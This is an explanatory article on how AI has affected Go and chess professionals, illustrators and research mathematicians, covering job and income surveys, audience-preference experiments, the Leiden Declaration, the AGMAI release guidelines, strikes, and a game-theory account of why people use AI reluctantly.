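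The machines also made cheating easy, since a phone can now beat the world champion. In Go, the Korea Baduk Association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year in 2020 for using AI in an online game. Cheating is hard to prove from the moves alone. In *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, winners' moves fell short of the program's by 3.43 points on average and losers' by 3.88. Because this difference is small, a player who gets help only two or three times in a game may just appear to be playing well that day. Like artists who film themselves drawing, honest players therefore have to accept some suspicion, as well as searches.

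Go has done less well than chess. Myongji University in South Korea decided in 2024 to close its department of Go studies as interest in the game shrank. Young Koreans had been losing interest in Go before 2016, so this may have little to do with AlphaGo. Stars still win large prizes, and Shin Jin-seo got a car as well as cash from the two rich fans who paid for his match. Evidence on how players' incomes have changed is poor for both games, especially for ordinary professionals.

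The journalist and novelist Jang Kang-myeong expects what has happened in Go since 2016 to happen in many industries, according to the bookseller Librairie Coréenne. He interviewed 30 current and former Go professionals and six other experts for a book on the subject.

### What a tournament protects

Go and chess professionals have a protection that most workers lack, because tournaments exist to find out which person plays best. Organisers can ban machines and still sell that contest. Sponsors don't pay Shin Jin-seo for good Go moves, which anyone can get free from the program KataGo.

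Unlike a chess spectator, a publisher who needs a picture of a dragon is paying for the picture itself, and no rule stops her from getting it from a machine. Some art is more like a chess tournament. People go to a concert partly to watch a particular person play, and the organisers of a drawing competition can exclude generated pictures. The popularity of chess suggests that people will keep drawing and may keep admiring those who draw well. It doesn't suggest that anyone will pay for book covers, so it is little comfort to the illustrators who sell them.

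Research mathematicians are also badly protected. The International Mathematical Olympiad can go on giving medals to teenagers, but no referee keeps models out of research. In a story from the appendix to the MIT survey, which DeepTech retells, a research group showed a visiting academic a problem that had occupied them for months, and they all agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later he emailed the head of the group a complete AI-generated proof. A chess player who did something similar would risk a ban, but the group had only his promise to rely on.

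The comparison with Go also contains a warning for mathematicians. A talk abstract from the Santa Fe Institute describes five centuries in which Go masters devoted their lives to understanding strategy, each generation building on the last. It raises the question of why anyone should go on doing so if AI can show the ultimate strategy. Professional Go was partly research and partly competition, and the competition still pays the players while they work out what is left of the research. Lee Sedol could have stayed for the competition, but he apparently cared more about the research. Mathematicians who work on open problems have no competition audience to fall back on.

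### Is mathematics like a board game?

The German Mathematical Society's executive committee rejected the comparison with Go and chess on 13 November 2026, DeepTech reports. It said that mathematics, unlike a board game, is not a closed system that training can exhaust, and that mathematicians do much more than check a machine's results. A program can improve at Go by playing against itself millions of times because the board and rules are fixed and the winner is clear, but mathematicians can invent new objects, change their definitions and decide that a different question is more interesting.

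In Laura Schmitt's *Macht KI bald Mathematik ohne Menschen?* (2026), three mathematicians at the University of Vienna took a similar view after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They said that mathematics had changed for ever but involved more than solving problems.

This is a fair description of mathematics as a whole, but one large part of it has become much like a game. Once somebody has stated a conjecture in Lean, the starting point and the permitted steps are fixed, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Google DeepMind used this to build AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems with a method adapted from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. A later system, AlphaProof Nexus, has proved several conjectures that had been open for decades, including nine of Erdős's problems. Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus (2026) assessed that system for the Science Media Center Germany in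 *KI in der Mathematik*. They saw clear progress but did not think that such systems could replace people yet.

AlphaGo beat Lee without exhausting Go. Lantz points out that a perfect solution to the game may be beyond any computer that anyone could physically build, but AlphaGo only had to be better than the best person. In the same way, even if mathematics is inexhaustible, AI could get better than people at every part of it, including choosing questions. We don't know whether it will, but the society's argument doesn't rule it out.

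The part of mathematics that most resembles a game also earns mathematicians credit for being first, and that credit leads to jobs. Moritz Kaßmann, a German mathematician quoted by DeepTech, wants universities to give more weight to clear explanation, building a community and opening up new directions. The society called for better conditions for young mathematicians. Universities could do what Kaßmann suggests, much as chess organisers changed the starting position, but they would also have to keep funding the posts.

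Some respondents to the MIT survey doubted that anyone would. In October the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to pay for workshops and for checking results produced with AI. One mathematician commented on Terence Tao's blog that the money would cover only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

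## Do buyers and employers still want human work?

Some illustrators who feared AI would replace them have already lost work to it. In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46% of respondents said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. There is no comparable figure for mathematicians. Because universities fill most posts many months in advance, much of what young mathematicians fear has not had time to happen.

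### What illustrators have lost

Of the 549 illustrators who responded to the association, more than half had earned less from illustration over the past 12 months, and 22% reported a drop of more than half, according to Beijing News's *AI冲击插画行业* (2026). Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the loss over that year, just over half put it at £2,500 or more, 40% at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. This group included at most about 250 people (46% of the 549), so no more than about 60 illustrators can have reported losing £10,000 or more.

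Clients who still hire illustrators are asking for different things. *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* (The Bookseller, 2026) quotes the association as saying that AI is changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out". In the survey, 62% of respondents had received AI-generated pictures in a client's brief or mood board (a collage showing the look the client wants). Clients had asked 36% to copy, alter or redraw an AI picture, and had pressed 31% to accept lower fees and 27% to work faster. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comics artists had both lost jobs to AI and found work refining its drawings.

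The 46% is probably too high for the profession as a whole, because illustrators who had just lost a client had more reason to reply than those with plenty of work. In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators said that some illustrators were already seeing lower fees, shorter deadlines and imitations of their style, and that it wanted decision-makers to understand what was happening.

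The rise from 32% in 2025 to 46% in 2026 is also hard to interpret. The question seems to cover any loss so far, so people who had lost work by 2025 would still answer yes in 2026, and the figure would go up even if clients were replacing illustrators at a steady rate. The mix of respondents may have changed too. In 2026, 60% of those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the rest. Given the overall figure of 46%, about two in five respondents must have belonged to such a group. If that share was smaller in 2025, the change could explain some of the rise, but not all of it, because even the 36% among the less affected respondents is higher than the overall figure for 2025.

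Still, The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* describes an earlier survey of 787 Society of Authors members, in which a quarter of the illustrators said they had lost work to AI.

The illustrators' association warns against blaming AI for everything, since the economy is weak and clients have been cutting their creative budgets for years. Lost work also doesn't always mean lower income. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports a survey of about 600 members of the UK's Association of Photographers, a fifth of its membership. Although 58% had lost work to AI and commissions were down, the respondents' income had risen by 10% in a year. Photographers may have charged more for the jobs that remained, or the survey may have missed those who did worst because they had already left the association.

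In the University of Cambridge survey, 39% of novelists said generative AI had already reduced their income, often because they had lost the other work that supports their fiction. But 85% expected it to reduce their income in future, so more than half of those who expected a loss had not yet reported one.

### Jobs in film, publishing and design

Surveys of working artists miss the people who have already given up. Employment figures can show how many jobs were lost, but not what caused the losses. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) found that US creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. The only comparable declines in modern times came with the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but the United States is not in a general recession now.

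Nearly half of the losses were in film and sound recording. Film and television alone lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total. Written publishing lost more than 70,000, and live broadcasting, streaming and graphic design also shrank after years of stability.

Politano, who writes about the US economy, gives several reasons why nobody can say how many of these jobs AI took. Media companies are reluctant to discuss their use of AI because they fear a public backlash and because disclosing it could weaken their copyrights, since US law protects only work that has a human author. Hollywood companies have also been merging and moving production abroad, while audiences have been leaving traditional media for people who make videos on social media. Newspapers and magazines were losing jobs for decades before ChatGPT.

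Politano thinks the best evidence of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. This is suggestive, but viewers switching from television to YouTube would produce much the same pattern, and live events were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022. Film lost the most jobs, even though AI could barely produce a few usable seconds of film for the first half of those four years. Hollywood's writers and actors also went on strike for months in 2023.

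The count covers everyone in these industries, including accountants and electricians. Such figures usually leave out the self-employed, so an illustrator who loses half her clients may not appear in them.

To isolate the effect of AI, researchers need to compare work that it can do with work that it can't. Suppose that adverts for freelance illustrators fall from 1,000 a month to 750 after image generators appear, while adverts for jobs that AI can't do fall from 1,000 to 900 because of a slow economy. Without AI, adverts for illustrators should also have fallen to about 900, so the generators seem to have reduced them by a further 150, or about 17%.

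In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu used this method on adverts from a large freelancing website. They found that image generators had reduced adverts for image creation by 17%, the same as in the example. Within eight months, ChatGPT had reduced adverts by 21% for the kinds of writing and coding it could do most easily. The method assumes that both groups of adverts would have moved together without AI, which nobody can check directly. Freelancing websites also attract clients who want something quick and cheap, and those clients are probably the most willing to switch to AI. But the study covers a period when image generators still drew hands with too many fingers, and today's software might have a larger effect.

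Some figures look better for artists. Adobe compared US job adverts at two dates six months apart and found more openings for creative professionals at the second, with more employers asking for AI skills. The company concluded that AI was redistributing work, not replacing people. But two dates are too few to establish a trend, and job adverts don't show how many jobs employers have cut. In an article for Gallup, Christos Makridis reports finding no general collapse in artists' work. In *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, he suggests that artists are producing more work and more versions of it, and that their hours may rise before their pay does.

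Politano and Makridis may both be right. Politano counts jobs in creative industries, while Makridis studies people in artistic occupations, who work in all kinds of industries. A designer at a supermarket chain has an artistic occupation but doesn't work in a creative industry, and her job may be fairly safe while a film studio lays off hundreds of people.

### Do audiences care who made it?

A publisher may hesitate to replace an illustrator if readers object to AI covers. But people who prefer a human picture to an AI one may just think it is better. Researchers can separate the two explanations with a labelling experiment, in which they show everyone the same picture but tell a randomly chosen half that a person made it and the rest that AI did. Any difference in the average rating that is too large to be chance must then come from the label.

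In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues randomly labelled AI-made paintings as human-made or AI-made. People liked the paintings more when they were labelled human-made, and rated them as more beautiful, more profound and worth more. A second experiment found the same preference, and suggested that the story and effort people saw in a painting affected how much the label changed their enjoyment of it.

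Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar found similar results in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023). People valued pictures less if they thought AI had made them, even when they couldn't tell the pictures from human work or believed a person had worked with the AI. They also judged a human-labelled picture to be more creative when they saw it beside AI-labelled ones. This suggests that large numbers of AI pictures could make human ones seem more special.

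Newer experiments have found that the preference for human work extends to writing, but one casts doubt on whether readers will pay more for it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans ran 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people and found a modest but persistent penalty for creative writing that readers believed was AI-generated. Martin Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, described another experiment in The Conversation in 2025. More than 650 people read the beginning of a story by ChatGPT. Half were told that AI wrote it, and half were told that a human author, Jason Brown, did. Those who knew about the AI found the story more predictable and less authentic, but they were willing to spend about as much money and time as the others to read the ending.

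Public opinion surveys tend to produce stronger reactions. In *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, Béchard and Kreiman asked 150 US adults to name their favourite work of art and then imagine learning that AI had made it without any human involvement. About 62% said they would like it less, 32% said their feelings wouldn't change and nearly 5% said they would like it more. With so few people, the 62% could be off by about eight percentage points by chance alone. Respondents also had to predict their own feelings, which is hard, and none had to choose between real pictures or pay for one.

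The respondents accepted some uses of AI. Forty-two percent would call someone who makes art with AI an artist if that person gave it significant guidance, and another 13% would do so without that condition. More than a third said AI was acceptable in digital art, and slightly fewer said so of poetry and fiction. Respondents found it least acceptable in films, television and podcasts. This is bad news for digital illustrators, because people were most willing to accept AI in the kind of work illustrators sell.

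### Why a preference may not become a purchase

People who sincerely prefer human work may still do little to keep artists employed, because they often aren't the ones who hire the artist. For example, a reader buys a novel mainly for the story, and the publisher chooses the cover.

Suppose an illustrator charges £1,000 for a cover and an AI version costs £50. If the publisher earns £2 from each copy, the book has to sell 475 more copies with the illustrator's cover to make up the difference. If it sells only 300 more, buyers have shown that they prefer the illustrator's cover, but the publisher is still £350 better off with AI.

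Buyers may also not know whether the work they are getting was made with AI. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports a newer Envato survey of 1,033 creatives, in which 58% used AI every day and more than half did not tell their clients. Clients who want human work can't choose it if they don't know which work is human, and most people can't hear the difference between AI and human songs. Makridis therefore expects reliable proof of a work's origin to become economically important if audiences value human work.

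Only one in four of Envato's respondents reported any financial benefit from AI. Respondents may be passing the savings on to clients through lower prices or faster work, which would fit the pressure on fees that illustrators describe.

Music offers an earlier example of people loving art without paying much for it. In 2000 the band Metallica sued Napster, a service where fans swapped its recordings for free. The band won, but file-sharing continued elsewhere and record companies lost much of their power to set prices. As Politano points out, a month of streaming nearly all recorded music now costs about as much as one Metallica album did then. Musicians came to rely more on concerts, but illustrators have no obvious equivalent.

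Some illustrators may be able to attract clients because their work is made by a human. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* describes illustration agents who said at the end of 2025 that some of their artists had thrived, in a sense because of AI, as clients wanted visible brushstrokes. In 1899 the economist Thorstein Veblen similarly observed that buyers ranked handmade goods above comparable machine-made ones. But agents have an interest in saying that business is good, and AI can imitate a brushstroke. Illustrators who rely on this market will probably need clients who trust that they painted the pictures themselves. There may not be enough of these clients to replace the ordinary commissions that other illustrators have lost.

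### Who pays for mathematics?

Universities employ most research mathematicians and pay them partly to teach. Engineers, economists and future schoolteachers need mathematics courses, so departments would still need lecturers even if AI could prove every theorem. Governments and private foundations fund much of the research through grants, which often support doctoral students and postdocs. A postdoc paid from a research grant is therefore more at risk from AI than a lecturer who teaches calculus to 300 students. DeepTech argues that demand for teaching will give today's young mathematicians only a few years to adapt.

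A respondent to the MIT survey compared the $40,000 a year that a postdoc costs with $2,000 for a professor's AI. The $2,000 is realistic, since OpenAI estimated that its ten results of 1 August would have cost roughly that much at public prices.

The comparison is most worrying for postdocs whose main job is to help a professor prove theorems. It is weaker for those who also teach. Departments also need postdocs to become the next generation of professors, but an individual professor may not give that much weight when deciding how to spend a grant. The respondent described what universities might do and did not report that any had done it.

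Young mathematicians had poor odds of getting a permanent academic job even before AI could prove theorems. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) estimates that roughly 30% of people with a PhD in mathematics get one. The estimate counts only those who later supervised PhD students, so it misses people with permanent jobs at colleges that don't award PhDs. Still, a large share of the MIT respondents would probably have left academia without AI. A rise in departures over the next few years will be hard to interpret unless researchers compare it with this baseline.

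### Money for checking proofs

AI has also created work for mathematicians, and a $15 million programme from the Simons Foundation (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will pay for some of it. The total combines money with other resources, and mathematicians will submit proposals to the foundation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). One aim is to agree on standards for reviewing AI-assisted results. OpenAI pledged $5 million. 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), a Chinese report, says that Anthropic promised the same amount in money, computing and access to Claude, but EconoTimes says the announcements gave no separate figure for Anthropic.

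There is plenty to check. According to 新智元, only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release included material in Lean, and the company revised 14 manuscripts on the day it withdrew three. MIT professor Justin Solomon said he gave up on the company's Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages. Terence Tao has warned that mathematics is moving from a shortage of proofs to an abundance, and that people may not be able to verify and understand them fast enough.

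But a need for human work creates jobs only if somebody pays for them. If the whole $15 million were cash, it would pay for about 190 two-year posts at the respondent's $40,000 a year. The mathematician who guessed on Tao's blog that it would cover only a few dozen must have assumed a much higher cost per post, perhaps including benefits and overheads. Either number is small for a worldwide profession, and the programme is not mainly for salaries. DeepTech reports criticism that the programme helps AI companies work through their own output but does nothing about permanent jobs. The foundation has since invited applications for its *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), with a deadline of 1 December. In November OpenAI said it would give as many as 200,000 researchers free access to its models in an expansion of its existing offer, which helps people who already have a research job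 more than those looking for one.

### Has hiring fallen yet?

One respondent to the MIT survey said that several papers their collaborators were writing had become unpublishable after this year's AI announcements, wiping out months of work. Such losses can hurt a young mathematician's chances of getting a job, but they don't show how many jobs there are. Three quarters of respondents predicted that AI would make tenure-track posts harder to get.

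Hiring figures for 2026 would be weak evidence about this forecast even if they were complete. American mathematics departments usually advertise in the autumn and make most of their offers between January and April, for jobs that start in late summer, so they had filled most of their 2026 posts before the unit distance result in May and well before the Navier–Stokes proof. A fall in hiring for 2026 would more likely be due to the cuts in US research funding than to either result. Most new undergraduates had also chosen their universities before the results came out.

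Universities could also keep the jobs but struggle to find people who want to train for them. Gireeja Ranade, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, raises both possibilities in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (2026). The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a student came to her office and asked to talk about it because "I really need some therapy." Another had lost the motivation to put in any effort. If many students react like this, universities may get fewer applicants for mathematics PhDs even before they cut any posts. Applications for 2027 are due this winter, so departments will soon know whether they are getting fewer.

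## What do artists and mathematicians do about AI?

Some artists and mathematicians refuse to use generative AI, and some campaign for rules about it. Others hide unfinished work, film themselves working, use AI against their own wishes, or change what they do for a living. One person may do several of these. In the August essay that urged mathematicians to stop collaborating with AI companies, the PhD student tasmin also wrote that she found language models "extremely fun to use".

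### Refusing to use AI

Refusal is a deliberate decision not to use generative AI, so it doesn't include people who just haven't got round to trying it. Some of the visual artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed had tried it early on. One experimented with Midjourney before its public release, but stopped on learning that it had been trained on artists' pictures without their permission. Another kept trying to make pictures and short animations but never got a usable result. Better software might win back the second artist, but it wouldn't resolve the first one's objection.

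Refusing to use AI is easier for artists whose clients dislike it too. One illustrator had "a somewhat curated clientele", many of whom hired the artist partly for not using AI. Another, who also makes traditional prints, said that AI pictures had "just brought me more customers". These artists refuse on principle, but refusing also brings them work, so it is hard to know how many would still refuse if their customers stopped caring.

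Even artists who firmly refuse to use AI can't always keep it out of their work. One 3D artist who never uses image generators has had to start from AI pictures that clients supplied. Artists also have little control over pictures they have already published, but two free programs from the University of Chicago, Glaze and Nightshade, let them alter a picture almost invisibly so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. Jiang's team notes that hardly anyone has studied how artists use such tools.

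Mathematicians who want to refuse AI can join the Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which announced its founding on 12 September, four days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. It said that it would protect mathematics from "the jaws of AI companies". Joining is free and the list of members is public. According to its *Members* page, members promise not to give commercial AI companies labour, mathematical knowledge, advice or publicity. They also promise not to publish mathematical texts that AI wrote, including referee reports and lecture notes, and to tell their collaborators about both promises. Those who join its "AI-free caucus" also do without AI when they look for proofs, explore examples or think up questions.

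By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). So about a third of the members of an association founded to resist AI have kept the option of using it in their research. About eleven times as many people had signed the Fields medallists' protest in September as had joined the caucus. This suggests that signing a protest is much easier than changing habits, although some mathematicians surely avoid AI without joining anything, and one can sign the protest and still like the software.

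Peter Scholze is the association's most famous member to refuse AI. His mathematical reason is that people learn nothing from a new elliptic curve given only as equations. That reason alone would not stop him from using AI to look up a reference, but he told the panel in Heidelberg that he wanted to be "some public figure that dies on that hill", so he apparently also means his refusal as an example to others. Kevin Buzzard, who has talked to members, writes on Xena that some joined because they worried about the planet or what AI might do to humanity.

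The mathematician Saul Freedman made the same choice for one project, telling his co-author at the outset that he wanted no AI in their work because of its environmental and social effects. They then solved the semiregularity problem, a question about highly symmetric networks that dozens of papers had discussed. The co-author reports in Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever* that two colleagues had tried the same problem with language models and failed. This happened in the summer of 2026, and newer models might now succeed.

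Marcel Goh, a PhD student at McGill University, avoids language models entirely. As tasmin retells his argument, a doctor would be wrong to refuse an AI tool that makes diagnoses faster and much more accurate, because patients would suffer. It is much less clear that an office worker or a commissioned digital artist has a duty to use AI merely to produce more. Goh thinks mathematicians are in the same position as the artist. The argument is good for most pure mathematics, but weaker for anyone whose theorems have urgent uses.

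Critics of refusal mostly say that it won't work. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) wrote that mathematicians should "*own*" the technology rather than fight it. He pointed out that much of their funding comes from teaching engineers and computer scientists, and that engineering departments will not send students to courses that leave out a tool every engineer uses. Avigad acknowledges that he directs an institute that promotes such tools, but his point about teaching doesn't depend on that. Etingof and Gerovitch say there is "no button to opt out", although they also want colleagues to respect "AI-vegan" mathematicians. Mathematicians can still choose not to use AI themselves, but they will be working in a field where others use it.

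### What mathematicians have demanded

In September 2025 some 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians met in the Dutch city of Leiden. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 2 June. They ask different things of different people:

- Mathematicians should disclose the AI they use, answer for any errors, name only humans as authors, and consider whether to use a given tool at all.
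- Mathematical societies and funders should set rules for publishing, help authors keep their papers out of training data, provide lawyers for members who negotiate with companies, and support laboratories that are independent of industry.
- Governments should regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing, and consult experts instead of believing press releases.
- AI companies that work with mathematicians should meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other, and let employees criticise company policy openly.

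As The Next Web noted, none of this opposes AI in mathematics as such. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and 4,445 people have signed it. tasmin thought it unobjectionable but too weak. profbachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objected that AI proofs will soon outnumber human ones and dilute the credit people get, and found no recommendation that would prevent this. That objection seems right, because rules about authorship can stop a company from taking credit for a person's idea but can't stop the human share of new theorems from shrinking. OpenAI also did not follow the rules in September, when it named itself as the author of its Navier–Stokes paper.

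The 25 Fields medallists published their statement three days after that proof. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that they had no time to consult more widely. The medallists argue that companies use famous problems as benchmarks to show off their models, while mathematicians use them to find new ideas, and that a rush of answers without proper explanation could ruin the conditions in which new ideas develop. They want mathematicians, companies and society to deal with this urgently, but they propose no particular measure. This vagueness probably helped them to agree, since the signatories include both Scholze, who refuses to use AI, and Yu Deng, who in July expected to enjoy working with it.

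The economist Joshua Gans was unimpressed. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, Gans (2026) pointed out that mathematicians had themselves offered a million dollars for a solution, without excluding computers. He noted that nobody wrote a sad letter when the reclusive Grigori Perelman solved another of the prize problems in 2002. He added that nobody had complained beforehand, and that anyone who values working on the problem can still try to solve it without looking at the answer.

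Gans is wrong that nobody complained, because the Leiden group had objected in June to companies using mathematics as advertising. Perelman is also a poor comparison, since he solved one problem and other mathematicians had years to absorb his ideas. Gans's last point is harder to dismiss. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls that at about 11 he tried to prove a case of Fermat's Last Theorem that Leonhard Euler had settled two centuries earlier. He failed but learned a lot. He didn't know that Euler had proved it, and a PhD student today can't easily remain so unaware.

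Five days after the medallists, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the existential risk from AI. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) explains that mathematicians can see how fast AI is improving and should say loudly that this is very worrying. People often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the risk to promote their products, and the Fellows hoped to be more believable. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign because he has worked with the AI industry.

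### The Advisory Group and OpenAI

Timothy Gowers soon joined AGMAI, a group with more specific demands. On 21 September, OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model which began training on 28 August had already solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they formed AGMAI instead. It is an independent group of nine that takes no payment and offers advice to any AI company.

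Many colleagues doubted AGMAI's independence. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, complained of "a torrent of misinformation" and said that the nine members had signed nothing restricting what they could say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. OpenAI still chose the timing and the question, which was how to release results it already had.

More than 600 mathematicians sent the group their views. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published on 29 September, the members first ask companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Since they expect companies to carry on, they also set out how to release the results. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, that person should publish it in a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should:

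- search the literature and cite earlier work, even if the model found the same ideas independently
- have a model rewrite the proof as a readable paper
- deposit it in a scholarly archive that no AI company controls
- publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost
- provide a formal proof where possible
- explain how it chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve
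- pay for people to understand the result, through existing non-profit bodies that decide how to spend the money.

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later, which provided an early test of the recommendations. The company continued its private testing, but figures on how many problems the model had tried came out that month, and the Simons Foundation's $15 million programme resembles the funding AGMAI had in mind. However, fewer than half of the main results came with material in Lean, and Dana Moshkovitz could not read the paper on her own problem without AI's help. Companies seem more willing to spend a little money or give up a little publicity than to stop private testing.

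Companies can also ignore all of this advice, so tasmin wanted mathematicians to use their power as workers by refusing to check proofs, accept free subscriptions or take jobs. In August she could argue that companies needed experts to confirm their results. Formal proofs have weakened that argument, since a computer can now do most of the checking. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers did the rest in about a day. Companies still need people to explain the results, but a boycott would only work if nearly everyone qualified to do so joined it.

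### Strikes and consent campaigns

Letters and petitions have mostly brought publicity, but some artists have won enforceable rules on AI by going on strike, because film studios and game companies can't easily work without them.

| Action | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US screenwriters' strike, May–September 2023 | Film studios must limit AI in scriptwriting | Under the 2023 contract, studios can't credit AI as a writer or make writers use it |
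| US screen actors' strike, July–November 2023 | Studios must not copy actors digitally at will | The 2023 contract requires consent and pay for digital replicas |
| Authors Guild open letter, July 2023 | AI companies must ask, credit and pay writers whose books they train on | Thousands of writers signed, but no general agreement followed |
| US video game performers' strike, July 2024–June 2025 | Game companies must not copy voices and movements at will | The 2025 contract requires consent and disclosure |
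| *Statement on AI training*, October 2024 | Nobody should train AI on creative work without a licence | Tens of thousands of artists signed, but there is no general ban |
| UK musicians' silent album and open letter, February–May 2025 | The government must drop a plan to allow training unless owners object, and make companies reveal what they use | Parliament passed its data bill in June 2025 without the disclosure rule |

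Both film contracts were due to run out in mid-2026, so the unions have had to bargain over AI again.

Most illustrators can't strike as the screenwriters did. Only 38% of the artists in Jiang's survey worked in an industry with any organised labour, and 12% belonged to a union or similar body. Freelancers with hundreds of clients have no single employer to strike against, and US competition law makes it risky for them to agree on prices. More than half of the respondents thought AI had reduced their bargaining power, while 6% thought it had increased it. Lawsuits have probably been the most effective way for illustrators to press their demands so far, although Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated copies went to the copyright holders of books.

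### Secrecy and proof

Some young mathematicians have stopped discussing unfinished work. tasmin explains why with her own example. She has a good strategy for proving a result that would take another person three to six months and about 70 pages to write up. Telling a colleague used to be safe, because stealing the idea would have been rude and taken a lot of work. Now anyone who hears the strategy could give it to a model, which she thinks might write the proof for about $200.

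Her fear has some basis, since the visiting academic promised not to use AI on his hosts' problem and then emailed them an AI-generated proof. Something similar had already happened to a team working in the open. In 2024 the student Sidharth Hariharan and the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska began translating her proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions into Lean, and volunteers later joined. A company called Math Inc. contributed in November 2025, then went silent. Early in 2026 Hariharan learned that its AI had finished the translation, and Avigad remembers him turning up at the office door "looking pale".

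Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so the finished proof was worth little in itself. The team had wanted to understand the argument better and build a library that others could use, and they feared people would lose interest once Math Inc. declared the project complete. The company did agree to share the credit and help tidy up the code, but its AI had relied on almost two years of planning that the team had made public.

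Mathematicians who use AI to beat another group to a result can still share the credit. Aluna Rizzoli used an OpenAI model to write a program that took 43 hours to find a mathematical object another group had been seeking for more than two years. He emailed the group and invited them to write the paper with him. He gave up sole credit by doing so, which may be harder for a postdoc who needs a job.

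A student who keeps the problem she is working on secret gets no advice on it, and a company may still solve it independently with its own model.

Artists now need to show more of how they work than they used to. One illustrator in Jiang's survey felt that people online now look at art "less to enjoy it" than to find out whether AI made it. Some artists record themselves drawing so that they have evidence if someone accuses them of using AI. Mathematicians face a milder version of this demand. The Leiden group wants authors to declare the AI they used, and tasmin wants them to publish their conversations with it. Disclosing AI use is much easier than proving that you didn't use it, since even a recording of an illustrator drawing can't show where she got the idea.

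### Using AI without wanting to

Many people use AI because someone tells them to. An animator who responded to Jiang said their company encouraged AI so strongly that it "feels mandatory". Another respondent's boss kept pushing AI even after every department using it had reported that it did some things fine and others much worse. An illustrator and their managers disagreed about AI so sharply that they "dance around the topic". An art director thought only the chief executive and the people just below him liked it.

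Some postdocs who dislike AI pay for subscriptions with their own money, though nobody orders them to. Competition can explain this. Suppose two postdocs, Ana and Ben, want the same permanent job, and both would much prefer mathematics without AI. The job is worth 10 points to each, and using AI makes their working lives worse by 3 points. If both use AI or neither does, each has a 50% chance of the job. If only one uses it, that person's chance rises to 90% and the other's falls to 10%.

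Ana's average points are 10 times her chance of getting the job, minus 3 if she uses AI. The table lists her points before Ben's.

| | Ben avoids AI | Ben uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana avoids AI** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **Ana uses AI** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ben avoids AI, Ana gets 6 points by using it and 5 by avoiding it. If Ben uses AI, she gets 2 by using it and 1 by avoiding it. She is better off using it either way, and so is Ben. They both end up with 2 points, although they would have had 5 each if neither had used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Ana and Ben both use AI despite opposing it, so counting subscriptions could wrongly suggest that they welcome it.

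The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Ana will use AI whenever the increase in her chance of getting the job, multiplied by what the job is worth to her, is greater than what she loses by using it. In the example, 40% of 10 is 4, which is more than 3. The same holds even if AI doesn't improve her chances, as long as she believes it does.

This also helps explain who can refuse to use AI. Scholze isn't competing for a job, so he loses little by refusing. Freedman presumably minded AI so much that no advantage would have been worth it. An illustrator whose art directors blacklist anyone they catch using AI is less likely to get work if she uses it openly, so refusing serves both her interests and her principles.

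Ana and Ben would both gain from an agreement to avoid AI, but each would be tempted to break it in private, as the visiting academic did. The association's public list of members makes breaking the promise more embarrassing, but only volunteers make that promise, and Ana's rival may not be one of them. Windows on Theory quotes a more drastic proposal, Weinreich's call for "total opposition to artificial mathematics". Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI. That would remove Ben's advantage in competing for those posts, if the department could tell who had avoided it.

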